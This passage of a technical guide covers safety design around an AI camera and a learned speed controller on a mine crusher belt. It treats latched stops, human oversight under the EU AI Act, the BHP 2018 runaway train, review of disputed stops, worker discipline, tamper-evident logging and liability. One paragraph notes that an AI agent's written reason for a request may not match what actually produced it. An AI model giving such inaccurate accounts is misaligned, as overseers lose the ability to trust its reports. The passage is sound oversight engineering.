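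No interlock should therefore depend on a handover. The learned speed controller allows more time, so the site can reduce the risk with a few rules. Only one party controls the speed at any moment, and the screen shows which. When the AI gives up control, a conventional controller brings the belt to a fixed low speed until the operator confirms that they have taken over. If nobody confirms within a set time, the belt stops. The scanner and camera work the same way whoever is in control.

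### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
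- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For machinery such as the crusher's camera, these requirements will come through the Commission's delegated acts, whose wording could differ.

The Article requires the power to "reverse" an output only as far as it is appropriate and proportionate, and its stated aim is to reduce risk. Read literally, that power could include cancelling a protective stop, and a supplier might offer a cancel button as proof of compliance. But a button that raises the crusher's death rate a hundredfold would work against the Article's aim. Cancelling a stop also differs from using the Article's stop button, which has to leave the system in a safe state.

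The crusher's design provides the oversight without the cancel button. If an operator switches off the camera's AI, the safety controller stops receiving the "clear" signal and the belt stops. The operator can overrule a "clear" signal by pressing the emergency stop. The site can also decide not to use the camera, but the belt then stays off until someone outside production approves other protection. In each case people have full control over the AI, but they cannot use that control to run the belt while a working device signals that someone is beside it.

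## Resetting, restarting and contesting a decision

Nobody at the crusher can cancel a protective stop triggered by the camera. The stop takes effect at once and holds until an authorised person resets the trip. People can still dispute whether the stop was right, and a later review can decide the question. Its finding may affect the interlock's settings or a worker's record.

### Latching, reset and restart

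The safety controller latches the stop, keeping the contactor open even after the scanner and camera signal "clear" again. Without a latch, the belt could restart under someone who had crossed the danger zone and fallen onto the belt.

IEC 61511 requires a process plant's safety system to hold the safe state until somebody resets it, unless the designers have specified otherwise. Under ISO 13849, the machine-control standard, a manual reset needs its own hand-operated device, which works only if all the safeguards are functioning. The reset only allows the controller to accept a separate start command. The 2015 edition also requires the reset to take effect when the operator releases the button, so taping the button down doesn't clear trips automatically.

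Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a machine may generally restart only when someone deliberately operates a control, although automatic restarts are allowed where they create no hazard. The operator must be able to check that nobody is in a danger zone, or the controls must prevent a start while someone is in one. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to get out or stop it from starting.

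The crusher's housing blocks the operator's view of part of the belt from the reset button. ISO 13849 suggests a second button inside the danger zone for such cases. The operator walks in, looks along the belt, presses the inner button, leaves and presses the outer one within a set time. Anyone who has to climb onto the belt locks off the motor's power supply with a personal padlock beforehand.

The inspection has to be very reliable. With two scanner tests a year, the site is only 0.00004 deaths a year below its target. Suppose one person in fifty who enters is still inside, out of sight, when the operator prepares to restart. If the inspection misses one such person in ten, restarts cause 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 deaths a year, twice the target.

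A siren that sounds before the belt moves and gets nine out of ten of those people clear would cut this to 0.00002. The site could then allow only two eight-hour bypasses a year with the camera alone, instead of four. But a siren doesn't help someone who is unconscious, who is also the least likely to answer when the operator calls out.

### Why the argument has to wait

Almost all of the camera's stops are false, but the crew should still leave the belt off and inspect the zone before discussing whether a stop was false, because this takes little production time. If each of the camera's 32 stops a year takes 15 minutes to inspect and clear, the site loses eight hours of production a year.

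Some alarms require a person to stop the machine, and that person may do something else first. AREEA, an employers' association for Australia's resources industry, describes a 2013 case involving a haul-truck driver at the Mt Owen mine in New South Wales. An alarm signalled an engine oil leak, which required an immediate shutdown, but the driver spent 96 seconds moving the truck to the bottom of a ramp. The employer dismissed her, and she claimed unfair dismissal. A driver could reasonably think it safer to stop at the bottom of a ramp, so a mine should decide beforehand whether its procedure allows this.

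Long stops can create new hazards. Wet rock may stick to the belt, so someone has to clear it by hand. Another crew may use the stop to work on the conveyor, which makes an earlier inspection out of date. The operator should inspect the zone again if the restart is delayed by more than a few minutes.

Repeated restarts are also dangerous. A motor draws several times its normal current while it starts a loaded belt, so repeated attempts in a row can overheat it. In a furnace, failed attempts to light a burner can leave unburnt fuel that the next spark ignites. If the conveyor trips again soon after a restart, the crew should find the cause before restarting it again.

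### The BHP train, 2018: a stop that expired

In November 2018, a protective stop on an iron-ore train in Western Australia lasted only about an hour. The protection used conventional logic, not AI (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712*, 2022).

The train was 2.9 kilometres long and weighed about 42,500 tonnes. Conventional train brakes apply when air pressure falls in a pipe that runs the length of the train. The mining company BHP had added an electronic system that could apply the brakes on all 268 ore cars through a cable, without lowering the air pressure in the pipe.

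| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3.38 am | On a downhill slope, a cable connector near the front came apart. The electronic system applied the emergency brakes, and the train stopped about two minutes later. |
| 3.53 am | The driver left the cab to apply handbrakes, without moving the brake handle to the position that empties the air pipe. |
| 4.38 am | Battery-powered devices on the cars behind the break shut down after 60 minutes, as designed, and released the brakes. |
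| About 4.40 am | The train rolled away with nobody on board. |
| 5.26 am | Controllers deliberately derailed the train at 144 km/h, after it had run about 91 km and reached 162 km/h. |

The derailment destroyed 245 ore cars, two locomotives and about 2 km of track, but injured nobody.

The 60-minute timer came from an industry standard and was meant to save the batteries. When the devices shut down, control passed to the conventional air brakes, which released because the brake pipe was still full of air.

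Handbrakes could not have replaced the electronic brakes in time. On that slope, every car needed its handbrake on. In 45 minutes, the driver had applied the handbrakes on all but the last 20 to 30 of the first 134 cars. At that pace, one person would have needed nearly two hours for all 268. A maintenance crew arrived to help but started on the wrong train.

The train's automatic protection system detected the movement and requested braking, then requested it again when the train passed a red signal and exceeded the speed limit. But this backup could only send its requests through the electronic system, which had already lost contact with most of the cars. It could not empty the air pipe itself.

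BHP had known about the problem since a similar stop in March 2017. The supplier confirmed the 60-minute limit the next day, and in April BHP told drivers to empty the pipe but didn't explain why. Nine of the 14 drivers who later needed the procedure didn't empty the pipe. The driver in 2018 said nobody had told them about the time limit.

The ATSB lists the driver's omission among the causes, along with a procedure that relied on memory, a weak risk assessment and BHP's failure to manage how its braking systems worked together. BHP now requires drivers to complete a form and confirm their actions with train control before leaving the cab.

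A stop should hold without power, signals or further action until somebody resets it. The crusher's spring-applied brake holds the belt this way, and the controller should still be in the tripped state when it restarts after a power cut. A timer is acceptable if it leaves the equipment in the safe state when it expires, like the one that ends a bypass by stopping the belt. The site should also test whether the brake can hold a loaded belt for as long as the longest planned stop, because a stopping test lasts only a few seconds.

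### Reviewing a disputed stop

Suppose the scanner stops the belt at night, the operator finds nobody, and the crew blames a falling rock. The site should handle the dispute in this order:

1. **Preserve the data.** Before restarting, the operator saves the original images and signals from before and after the stop, and notes who was nearby.
2. **Decide on the restart.** A trained operator may reset the trip after inspecting the zone, and the control room may then start the belt, even if nobody yet knows what caused the stop. If either device may be faulty, the belt stays off until a technician has tested it.
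3. **Classify the stop.** A safety engineer who doesn't answer for production calls it true if the evidence shows a person in the zone, false if it shows that the zone was empty, and undetermined otherwise.
4. **Decide on the threshold.** The engineer may propose a change, but the site senior executive approves it only after new tests.

The crew may point out that the camera detected nobody on replay, which is evidence of a false stop but not proof. Suppose the scanner stops the belt five times a year, 4.5 times for falling rock and 0.5 times for people. The camera correctly detects nobody in the 4.5 false stops, but it misses one person in ten, or 0.05 a year. A person was therefore present in 0.05 / 4.55, or about 1%, of the stops where the camera detected nobody. If the camera misses 40% of people in dust and all the stops happen in dust, the figure rises to about 4%.

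Treating the replay as proof would also hide the camera's failures. If the site labels a stop false whenever the camera detected nobody, it will never record the camera missing a person. Stops that only the scanner triggers are among the few chances to discover such a miss during operation.

When a camera triggered the stop, replaying the saved video may produce a different result from the live decision. The video may have been compressed or saved with fewer frames, or the replay may use a newer version of the neural network, and even small differences can change the output. The replay also won't show a person who was hidden from the camera behind a post.

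The engineer therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the camera, such as gate records, radio calls, the shape the scanner recorded and accounts from the crew. The site can also re-enact the event in similar light and dust, with the motor isolated. Someone stands where the scanner detected an object, and the engineer checks whether the camera detects them.

Undetermined stops should stay in the statistics. Suppose the engineer classifies 24 stops in one year as false, one as true and seven as undetermined. Between one and eight people entered the zone that year, whereas the safety case assumes one entry every two years. Eight entries would take the interlock out of HSE's low-demand mode. Even if the protection still failed on only 0.0006 of entries, expected deaths would be 8 × 0.0006 × 0.2 = 0.00096 a year, almost ten times the target. The site should find out why so many stops lack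 clear evidence before assuming they were false.

One false stop is a poor reason to raise the camera's threshold, because it shows little about how often false stops happen or how many people the camera would miss at the new setting. A review can also support lowering the threshold, for example if the scanner stopped the belt for someone the camera missed.

### When a stop leads to discipline

Cameras that monitor truck drivers for fatigue and distraction can also produce evidence against those drivers. *Eyes on Fatigue* (2022), from the Australian road safety programme NRSPP, describes one such system. It registers fatigue when the driver's eyes close for 1.5 seconds, and distraction when the driver's head is turned away from the road for 4 seconds at 40 km/h or more. It then sounds an alarm, vibrates the seat, or does both. Staff at a 24-hour centre decide whether the event was real, and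 contact the driver's company if they confirm fatigue.

At 40 km/h, a truck travels about 17 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the alarm has to sound before the centre makes its decision. If a mine connected the camera to the truck's brakes, they would also have to act before then. A decision to discipline the driver can wait, and it needs stronger evidence. If the crusher site treated every camera stop as enough evidence to discipline someone for entering the zone, nearly all of those decisions would be wrong.

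A driver can therefore accept that the truck had to stop but contest the penalty. They may argue that the camera system misclassified squinting in low sun as closed eyes, or accept that their eyes closed but blame the roster. The driver of the BHP train was on the sixth of seven 12-hour night shifts and usually slept five to six hours between them. The ATSB found that such rosters were likely to cause harmful fatigue on a significant proportion of occasions, though it did not conclude that fatigue contributed to the runaway.

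Discipline can also make fatigue harder to detect. Of BHP's completed fatigue questionnaires, 97.6% gave a low-risk score, which the ATSB called unrealistic. The ATSB noted anecdotal evidence that drivers may have been unwilling to report fatigue. Punishing drivers for camera alerts would give them another reason to hide their fatigue.

These cameras may produce more evidence about drivers' conduct than about tiredness. Most companies report about four distraction alerts for every fatigue alert, according to NHVR, Australia's heavy vehicle regulator.

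### What Australian tribunals have decided

The closest Australian cases concern phone use, covered cameras and conduct after an alarm or microsleep, rather than a fatigue camera stopping a truck. The Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, must actually be persuaded of a disputed fact before it finds a worker at fault. In one case, the evidence did not persuade a commissioner that a forklift driver was to blame for an accident. The commissioner reinstated the driver with back pay, and the Commission refused the employer permission to appeal.

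Camera evidence met that standard in *Saunders v Bengalla Mining Company* (2025), which Grammeno summarises for the website My Business. A haul-truck driver at a New South Wales coal mine lost her job after 19 years for allegedly using her phone ten times while driving. The truck's alertness camera did not show a phone, but it showed her looking down repeatedly and flashes of light on her face.

The company re-enacted her alternative explanations to test whether they could produce the same images. A similar re-enactment had earlier cleared another driver, who said he had used an e-reader while parked. After the dismissal, an expert concluded that the flashes were consistent with an iPhone's face recognition. The Commission upheld the dismissal. The re-enactments and the expert's evidence make this a stronger case than one that relies only on an alert, although the company should ideally have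 consulted the expert before dismissing her.

A fair process matters as well as the evidence. In another 2025 case, a driver covered a safety camera for 25 seconds while driving a 300-tonne mining vehicle at 35 km/h. He had also tested positive for a drug that his return-to-work plan prohibited. The Commission accepted that his employer had a valid reason to dismiss him, but awarded him eight weeks' pay because the employer had dismissed him at a two-minute meeting in a car park without letting him respond (Smeaton, 2025, *Procedural pitfalls during termination process give rise to successful unfair dismissal claim*).

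The evidence was weaker against a freight driver accused of spraying something on a camera lens. The Commission found that dismissing him on circumstantial evidence was harsh and unreasonable, according to Cooper Grace Ward's *Driver accused of tampering with driver-facing camera was unfairly dismissed* (2017).

Drivers are sometimes penalised for what they do after a dangerous event. Owner Driver's *FWC upholds driver dismissal over microsleep event* describes a dump-truck driver at BHP's Saraji mine who fell asleep briefly and hit the bank beside a haul road. BHP's investigation criticised the driver for driving on for about 2 km and for failing to report the incident properly or preserve the scene. The Fair Work Commission upheld the dismissal.

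Workers can also object before an employer installs the cameras. Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission decision approves driver monitoring system* reports that in 2014 the Fair Work Commission found no barrier to driver-facing cameras in the trucks of Toll, a transport company, despite union opposition. A later dispute was about whether Toll could extend its use of fatigue cameras. The Commission's *Toll Transport Pty Ltd v Transport Workers’ Union of Australia* (2018) lists the union's concerns, including whether Toll could use the data for anything other than safe driving.

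Toll's workplace agreement kept existing arrangements in place until such disputes were resolved. That rule suits a dispute about new monitoring, but it would be dangerous for a protective stop if people took it to mean the belt should keep running during a dispute.

### New South Wales law on digital work systems

New South Wales has passed a law on the risks that digital systems create for workers, but most of it had not taken effect by June 2026. The law received assent on 18 February, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. It defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which appears broad enough to include both the crusher's conventional scanner and its camera.

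The Act makes clear that an employer's existing safety duty covers these systems. A new section 21A also requires businesses to ensure that the way the systems allocate work doesn't put workers at risk. LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* lists excessive workloads, surveillance and discriminatory decisions among the risks to consider. A fatigue camera that only sounds an alarm probably doesn't allocate work, but software that uses the camera's alerts to change drivers' shifts probably does.

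Union officials with entry permits will be able to require help inspecting a system if they suspect a breach of safety law. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. A driver could benefit if an inspection revealed a faulty camera or an unsafe roster, but the power doesn't let the union reverse a stop or a dismissal.

In June, only the provisions for preparing guidelines on this inspection power were in force. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* says the rest can't start until at least a month after the guidelines are published, but the law firm Holding Redlich says the new safety duties can start without waiting for them.

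### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, other than a critical-infrastructure system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

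| Decision | Does Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|
| The camera stops the crusher's belt | No. The camera is high-risk as a safety component of machinery, not through Annex III. |
| An AI safety system shuts a valve on a public gas pipeline | No. Annex III lists the system, but Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure. |
| A mine dismisses a driver because of alerts from an AI system it uses to monitor drivers' behaviour | Probably. Annex III covers systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. |

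The exclusion makes little difference when the pipeline valve shuts, because shutting it is not a decision about a particular person. It could matter if the company later used the system's output to discipline a control-room operator. The operator could argue that the company was now using the system to evaluate workers, a purpose that Annex III lists separately. The company could reply that it was still a critical-infrastructure system.

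Article 86 also gives no right to have a decision reversed. A dismissed driver could learn how much weight the employer gave to the alerts and use that information in an employment claim. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, so until then drivers will probably have to rely on data protection and employment law.

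## Keeping records of automatic actions

Anyone who contests an automatic decision, or investigates an injury the interlock should have prevented, depends on data the site chose to keep beforehand. The site can decide what to keep by listing the questions an investigator would ask.

### From questions to a record

| Question | What the crusher has to record |
|---|---|
| What did the devices sense? | Camera images, scanner readings and dust levels, from 30 seconds before the stop to 30 seconds after it |
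| Which version decided? | The network's version number and checksum, its threshold and the map of the danger zone |
| What did it conclude? | The network's output and confidence for each image |
| Were the devices working? | Fault messages, lost signals, missing images and any active bypass |
| What did the interlock command? | The time the controller ordered each contactor to open |
| What did the equipment do? | The time each contactor reported opening, and the belt's speed until it stopped |
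| Who had authority? | The approval for the current settings, and the people on duty |
| Who intervened? | The identity of anyone who bypassed, reset or restarted anything |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators can use it to confirm that the site senior executive approved the network that made the decision. The site should also keep a copy of every network it has used, because nobody can rerun an old network from its version number alone.

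The command and the equipment's response need separate entries. If a contactor has welded shut, a controller that logs only its own commands will record a successful stop while the belt keeps running.

The images are needed because the network's output may be wrong. An entry reading "no person" doesn't show whether the zone was empty. The camera has to record continuously and save the latest images when something happens, so that there are images from before a stop.

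The log also has to identify the AI separately from people, as CISA advises. If the learned speed controller and the control-room operator shared a login, nobody could tell afterwards which of them had sped up the belt before an accident.

### A sample record of one stop

This invented record is for a stop on 14 May 2027. The camera was running network version 4.2 with a threshold of 0.30, and no bypass was active.

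| Time | Device or person | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07.10 | Camera | Captures an image |
| 02:14:07.25 | Camera | Person, confidence 0.62; stops sending "clear" |
| 02:14:07.30 | Safety controller | Orders the camera's contactor to open |
| 02:14:07.35 | Camera's contactor | Reports open |
| 02:14:07.40 | Scanner | Object 2.5 metres from the belt; stops sending "clear" |
| 02:14:07.45 | Safety controller | Orders the scanner's contactor to open |
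| 02:14:07.50 | Scanner's contactor | Reports open |
| 02:14:08.85 | Belt sensor | Speed zero |
| 02:21:10 | Operator 17 | Inspects the belt and presses the inner reset button |
| 02:21:40 | Operator 17 | Presses the outer reset button |
| 02:24:05 | Operator 9, control room | Starts the belt |

The belt stopped 1.75 seconds after the camera captured the image, within the 1.85 seconds the safety case allows. The camera detected the person 0.15 seconds before the scanner did, so the camera triggered the stop.

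That conclusion depends on the clocks. Suppose each device stamps its own entries and the camera's clock runs half a second fast. The log then shows the events in this order:

| Event | Recorded time | True time |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's contactor opens | 02:14:07.35 | 02:14:07.35 |
| Scanner detects an object | 02:14:07.40 | 02:14:07.40 |
| Camera captures the image | 02:14:07.60 | 02:14:07.10 |
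| Camera detects a person | 02:14:07.75 | 02:14:07.25 |

The contactor now seems to have opened before either device detected anything. An investigator might look for a wiring fault that doesn't exist, or decide that the camera reacted too late. A slow clock could instead make a late detection look on time.

Clocks can drift apart quickly enough for this to happen within a shift. A clock that gains 20 microseconds every second is half a second fast after about seven hours (0.5 / 0.00002 = 25,000 seconds). Even if the site corrects the clocks every hour, two that drift at this rate in opposite directions can differ by 0.14 seconds, almost the whole gap between the camera and the scanner. Correcting them every ten minutes reduces the difference to 0.024 seconds.

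A more robust method is for the safety controller to timestamp every signal on arrival, using one clock. The camera's "clear" signal already includes a counter, so the controller can also log the last count it received before the signal stopped. That count identifies the image that led to the stop, even if the camera's clock is wrong. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft European standard also known as prEN 50742, allows either running counters or timestamps to be used to relate logged events to each other.

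### Dangers that leave no trip

If both devices miss a person, the interlock doesn't trip and nothing is recorded. The site estimates that one in five of these undetected entries is fatal. In the other four, nobody is hurt and the site may never find out that the interlock failed. A log with no missed detections is therefore very weak evidence that the camera misses nobody.

The site can look for near misses by saving images on other occasions too:

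- when the access gate opens, even if the belt keeps running
- when one device reacts and the other doesn't
- when the network's confidence reaches half the threshold
- when a worker reports that someone got too close

Gate openings are the most useful of these because they don't depend on either device detecting anyone, though they miss people who climb over the fence. The confidence rule finds only people the network partly recognises, because a person it misclassifies as a rock may score close to zero.

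Reviewing random footage would catch very few entries. If an entry lasts ten seconds and happens once every two years, someone who watched an hour of video a week would see about one in 170.

### The limits of explanations

A laser scanner's log comes close to explaining a stop, because the scanner follows a simple rule that an engineer wrote down. The camera's log contains an image and a confidence score of 0.62, but it doesn't show what in the image produced that score. The score doesn't necessarily mean there was a 62% chance that a person was there. To know that, the site would have to check how often the network is right when it gives that score.

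Some tools are meant to fill this gap by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the output. A highlight over a worker's coat shows that the coat mattered, but not whether the network would have recognised the worker without it. CISA encourages operators to explore such tools where possible, but calls it "an open question" whether they are adequate for industrial systems.

With the original images and the archived network, an engineer can test the decision. Suppose a tarpaulin was hanging behind the worker in the sample record. The engineer removes it from a copy of the image and runs the network again. If the confidence falls from 0.62 to 0.08, the camera stopped the belt because of the tarpaulin and might have missed the worker anywhere else. The stop was correct, but the site shouldn't count it as evidence that the camera recognises people. Editing the image may itself confuse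 the network, so the engineer should confirm the result by re-enacting the scene with the motor isolated.

A language model's written explanation is weaker evidence. If an agent requests a higher belt speed and gives a reason, that reason is also generated text and may not match what produced the request. The site should log the reason as part of the request, not as an account of how the model reached its decision.

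### Storage and tampering

Continuous recording at ten images a second, with 2 megabytes per image, takes 1.7 terabytes a day, or about 630 terabytes a year. A one-minute recording of a stop takes only 1.2 gigabytes, so the crusher's stops, fewer than 40 a year, need less than 50 gigabytes. The network's 315 million outputs a year, at 20 bytes each, take about 6 gigabytes. The site can therefore keep every output and the recording of every stop, and delete most of the ordinary footage after two weeks.

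People who fear blame may want to change the records. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that ordinary software logs capture an agent's activity well enough, but that a company may struggle to prove six months later that nobody has modified them.

One solution is to chain the records together. The logging software computes a code *h* from each record *r* and the code before it:

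*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

H is a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum that is very hard to forge. If someone alters the record of stop 20, its code changes, and so does every later code. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the site should send the latest one each day to someone outside that person's control, such as an insurer. The chain reveals later changes but can't correct a record that was wrong from the start, for example because a clock was fast or somebody had covered the lens.

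CENELEC's draft requires logs to be protected against tampering and allows deletion only through an authorised procedure. Each deletion must itself be logged. Security measures must not slow the safety function, so the crusher's controller should open the contactor before writing the record. CISA recommends pushing data out of the industrial network so that a log server in the office doesn't give an intruder a way back to the controller.

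A full recorder disk must never prevent the interlock from stopping the belt. If the recorder fails, the belt can keep running because the scanner and camera still protect people. The site should limit this to one shift, since otherwise someone could easily hide a bypass by switching off the recorder.

### Images of workers

Recordings of the danger zone also show who was at work, when and with whom. Blurring faces in the originals would protect workers' privacy but spoil the evidence, because the network might respond differently to a blurred image. The site can instead restrict access to the originals and blur the copies it uses for training and meetings. In the log, it can replace names with numbers, as in the sample record, and keep the list that links numbers to names separately.

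European data protection law limits how long an organisation may keep personal data, and it takes precedence over the AI Act's minimum periods for keeping logs where the two conflict. A site therefore has a reason to delete ordinary footage quickly. The case for keeping images of a stop or near miss is much stronger because the site may need them to correct a dangerous fault. The site should tell workers beforehand whether it may use the images in disciplinary cases.

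### What the law requires

Most legal duties cover either changes to the equipment or its maintenance. Few clearly require a record of each automatic stop.

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, all control systems | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the machine is sold or put into service | 5 years after the upload |
| EU Machinery Regulation, self-evolving systems | Data on safety-related decisions by software | 1 year after collection |
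| prEN 50742 (draft) | Changes to safety software and settings | 5 years |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Ability of high-risk AI systems to log events automatically | None stated |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Logs under the control of the provider or user | 6 months |
| US rules on methane monitors in coal mines | Calibration tests | 1 year |
| US rules on proximity detection in coal mines | Checks, defects, repairs and training | 1 year |
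| Western Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2020 | Incidents that a business must report, such as deaths and serious injuries | 5 years |
| CISA's guidance (voluntary) | Timestamps, inputs and outputs of AI systems | None stated |

The two Machinery Regulation duties come from section 1.2.1 of Annex III to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The one-year duty covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. The meaning of "self-evolving" is unsettled, so this duty may not cover the crusher camera's frozen network. If it doesn't, the Regulation requires a record of each new version of the network but not of the stops the network makes.

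Both logs exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority asks for evidence, so an injured worker can't use these provisions to demand the data. Workers could argue that the same wording bars an employer from using the data to discipline them, but that argument would be harder to apply to recordings the mine makes for its own purposes.

CENELEC wrote prEN 50742 partly to explain how manufacturers can meet the five-year duty. National committees had until 27 February 2026 to comment on the draft. The draft defines an intervention as an action or event that changes software or data and so affects how the machine behaves. Raising the camera's confidence threshold would count, but opening a safety gate or tripping a light curtain would not, so the draft doesn't require a record like the sample above.

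Even for interventions, the draft requires little. The log must show the type of change and let people relate it to other events, but the minimum contents don't include who made the change. Manufacturers also don't have to keep the old software in the log. A mine operator who wants to know who raised a threshold, or to rerun an old network, has to arrange this independently.

The AI Act's logging rule, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is broader. High-risk systems must be able to record events that help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and monitor its operation. The Article sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, but not for safety systems.

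Article 19, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that sell high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for companies that use the systems.

Since the July 2026 change, none of these three Articles applies directly to the crusher camera. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the planned additions to the Machinery Regulation have to reflect Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. This could leave a gap, because a mine will often store the logs on its own server, and Article 19 covers only logs under the control of the provider, here the manufacturer. These rules would then not require the mine or the manufacturer to keep those logs.

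American mine operators have to calibrate methane monitors at least every 31 days and record the results. They also have to record checks, defects and repairs for proximity detection systems. They must keep both sets of records in a secure book or in a computer system that resists alteration. These records help investigators establish whether a device was in good order, but they don't show what it detected before an accident.

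### Records in a product liability claim

New EU rules on defective products give manufacturers a stronger reason to keep evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly includes software and covers products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive. People can claim for death and injury, but a mine can't claim for a damaged crusher, because the Directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

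If the belt injures a worker who then sues the camera's manufacturer, the worker normally has to prove that the camera was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Once the worker has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than as a file of millions of confidence scores.

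The court must presume that the camera was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the camera broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury
- technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the worker shows that one is likely

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Courts must also take into account whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. If a camera missed a worker, that counts seriously against the manufacturer, but it doesn't settle the case. If the manufacturer openly told buyers that the camera could miss up to one person in ten, it can argue that nobody was entitled to expect better.

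The crusher's record could decide such a case. If the images clearly show the worker and the network's output was "no person", the worker has strong evidence of a defect. If the camera detected the worker and the controller sent the command, but the contactor didn't open, the camera's manufacturer has a good defence. If the mine had bypassed the camera, the bypass alone may explain the injury. But if a defect also contributed, the mine's conduct doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the worker.

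Records of software versions and settings changes can also affect who is liable for a defect. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A reliable log would show whether the manufacturer had installed the faulty version or the mine had changed the settings.

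Disclosure under the Directive covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the mine holds the only log, a claimant who sues the manufacturer may not get it this way, although national court rules may offer another. Keeping no records would be risky for the manufacturer, even though it can't disclose data it doesn't have, because a court could still presume a defect on other grounds and the manufacturer would have little evidence to rebut it. The purchase contract should therefore state who keeps the records and who can obtain copies.

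The Directive doesn't make a mine liable merely for using a defective camera, so a claim against the mine would rest mainly on national law. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* that the EU has no general liability regime specific to AI. The European Commission formally withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive in October 2025. A year later, EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

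### How long the crusher site should keep its data

An injured person must start a claim under the Directive within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product was first sold or put into service, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

Suppose the manufacturer sells the camera in January 2027 and the belt injures a worker in March 2030. An investigation reveals the defect in March 2031, so the worker may have until March 2034 to sue. Data kept for only one year would disappear just as the investigation ended. The site therefore needs longer periods than the legal minimums:

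| Data | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary camera footage | 2 weeks |
| The network's output for every image | 1 year |
| Stops and near misses without injury, with images | 5 years |
| Injuries, with all related data | Until any claim has ended or expired |
| Networks, settings, approvals and test results | The camera's working life and 10 years after it |

Keeping ordinary footage for two weeks gives workers time to report a near miss after returning from a break. When someone reports one, the site should copy the footage before the recorder overwrites it.

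## Monitoring performance and approving changes

The assumptions in the crusher's safety case can become false after the site senior executive approves the interlock, even if nobody changes the equipment, so the site has to keep checking them. It should also decide in advance which results would make it stop relying on the camera, because a crew that is behind schedule will find reasons to wait for more data.

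### What to measure

| Measure | Assumption it tests | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real entries, from gate records, scanner stops and crew reports | One entry every two years | Two within a year | Find out why people approach the belt, and redo the hazard analysis |
| False stops | About 32 a year | Seven in a month, or none in two months | Check the lens, the threshold and any masked part of the image |
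| Misses, from staged entries, gate records and scanner stops | The camera misses at most one person in ten | Any miss | Fall back, then retest |
| Hours with the scanner bypassed | At most two eight-hour bypasses a year | 16 hours used | Stop the belt for any further scanner repair that year |
| Time from the first image to standstill | At most 1.85 seconds | Any slower stop | Keep the belt off until technicians fix the delay or the site enlarges the zone |
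| Dust, brightness, sharpness and missing images | Conditions match those in the tests | Readings outside the tested range | Fall back, and stage entries in the new conditions |

If the true rate is one entry every two years, the chance of two or more entries in a year is about 9%, and the chance of three or more is about 1.4%. The site should therefore treat the assumed rate as wrong after a third entry in a year.

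A fall in false stops can be worse than a rise, even if the crew welcomes it, because someone may have raised the threshold or dust may have coated the lens. At an average of 32 false stops a year, the chance of two months without any is about 0.5%.

Falling back means the site immediately stops relying on the camera and keeps the belt off unless someone outside production approves a locked gate and an attendant in its place. In a withdrawal, the executive also cancels the camera's approval until it passes the full set of tests again. The camera should stay connected in both cases because it can still trigger additional stops.

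### Weekly staged entries

The site can check whether the camera is getting worse by staging one entry a week with the motor isolated. At that rate, it takes 29 weeks to run the 29 trials that the approval test needed for one condition. If the camera misses a fraction *p* of people, the first miss comes after 1/*p* weeks on average.

| Miss rate | Average wait for the first miss | Chance of no miss in nine weeks |
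|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 weeks | 91% |
| 10% | 10 weeks | 39% |
| 30% | About 3 weeks | 4% |

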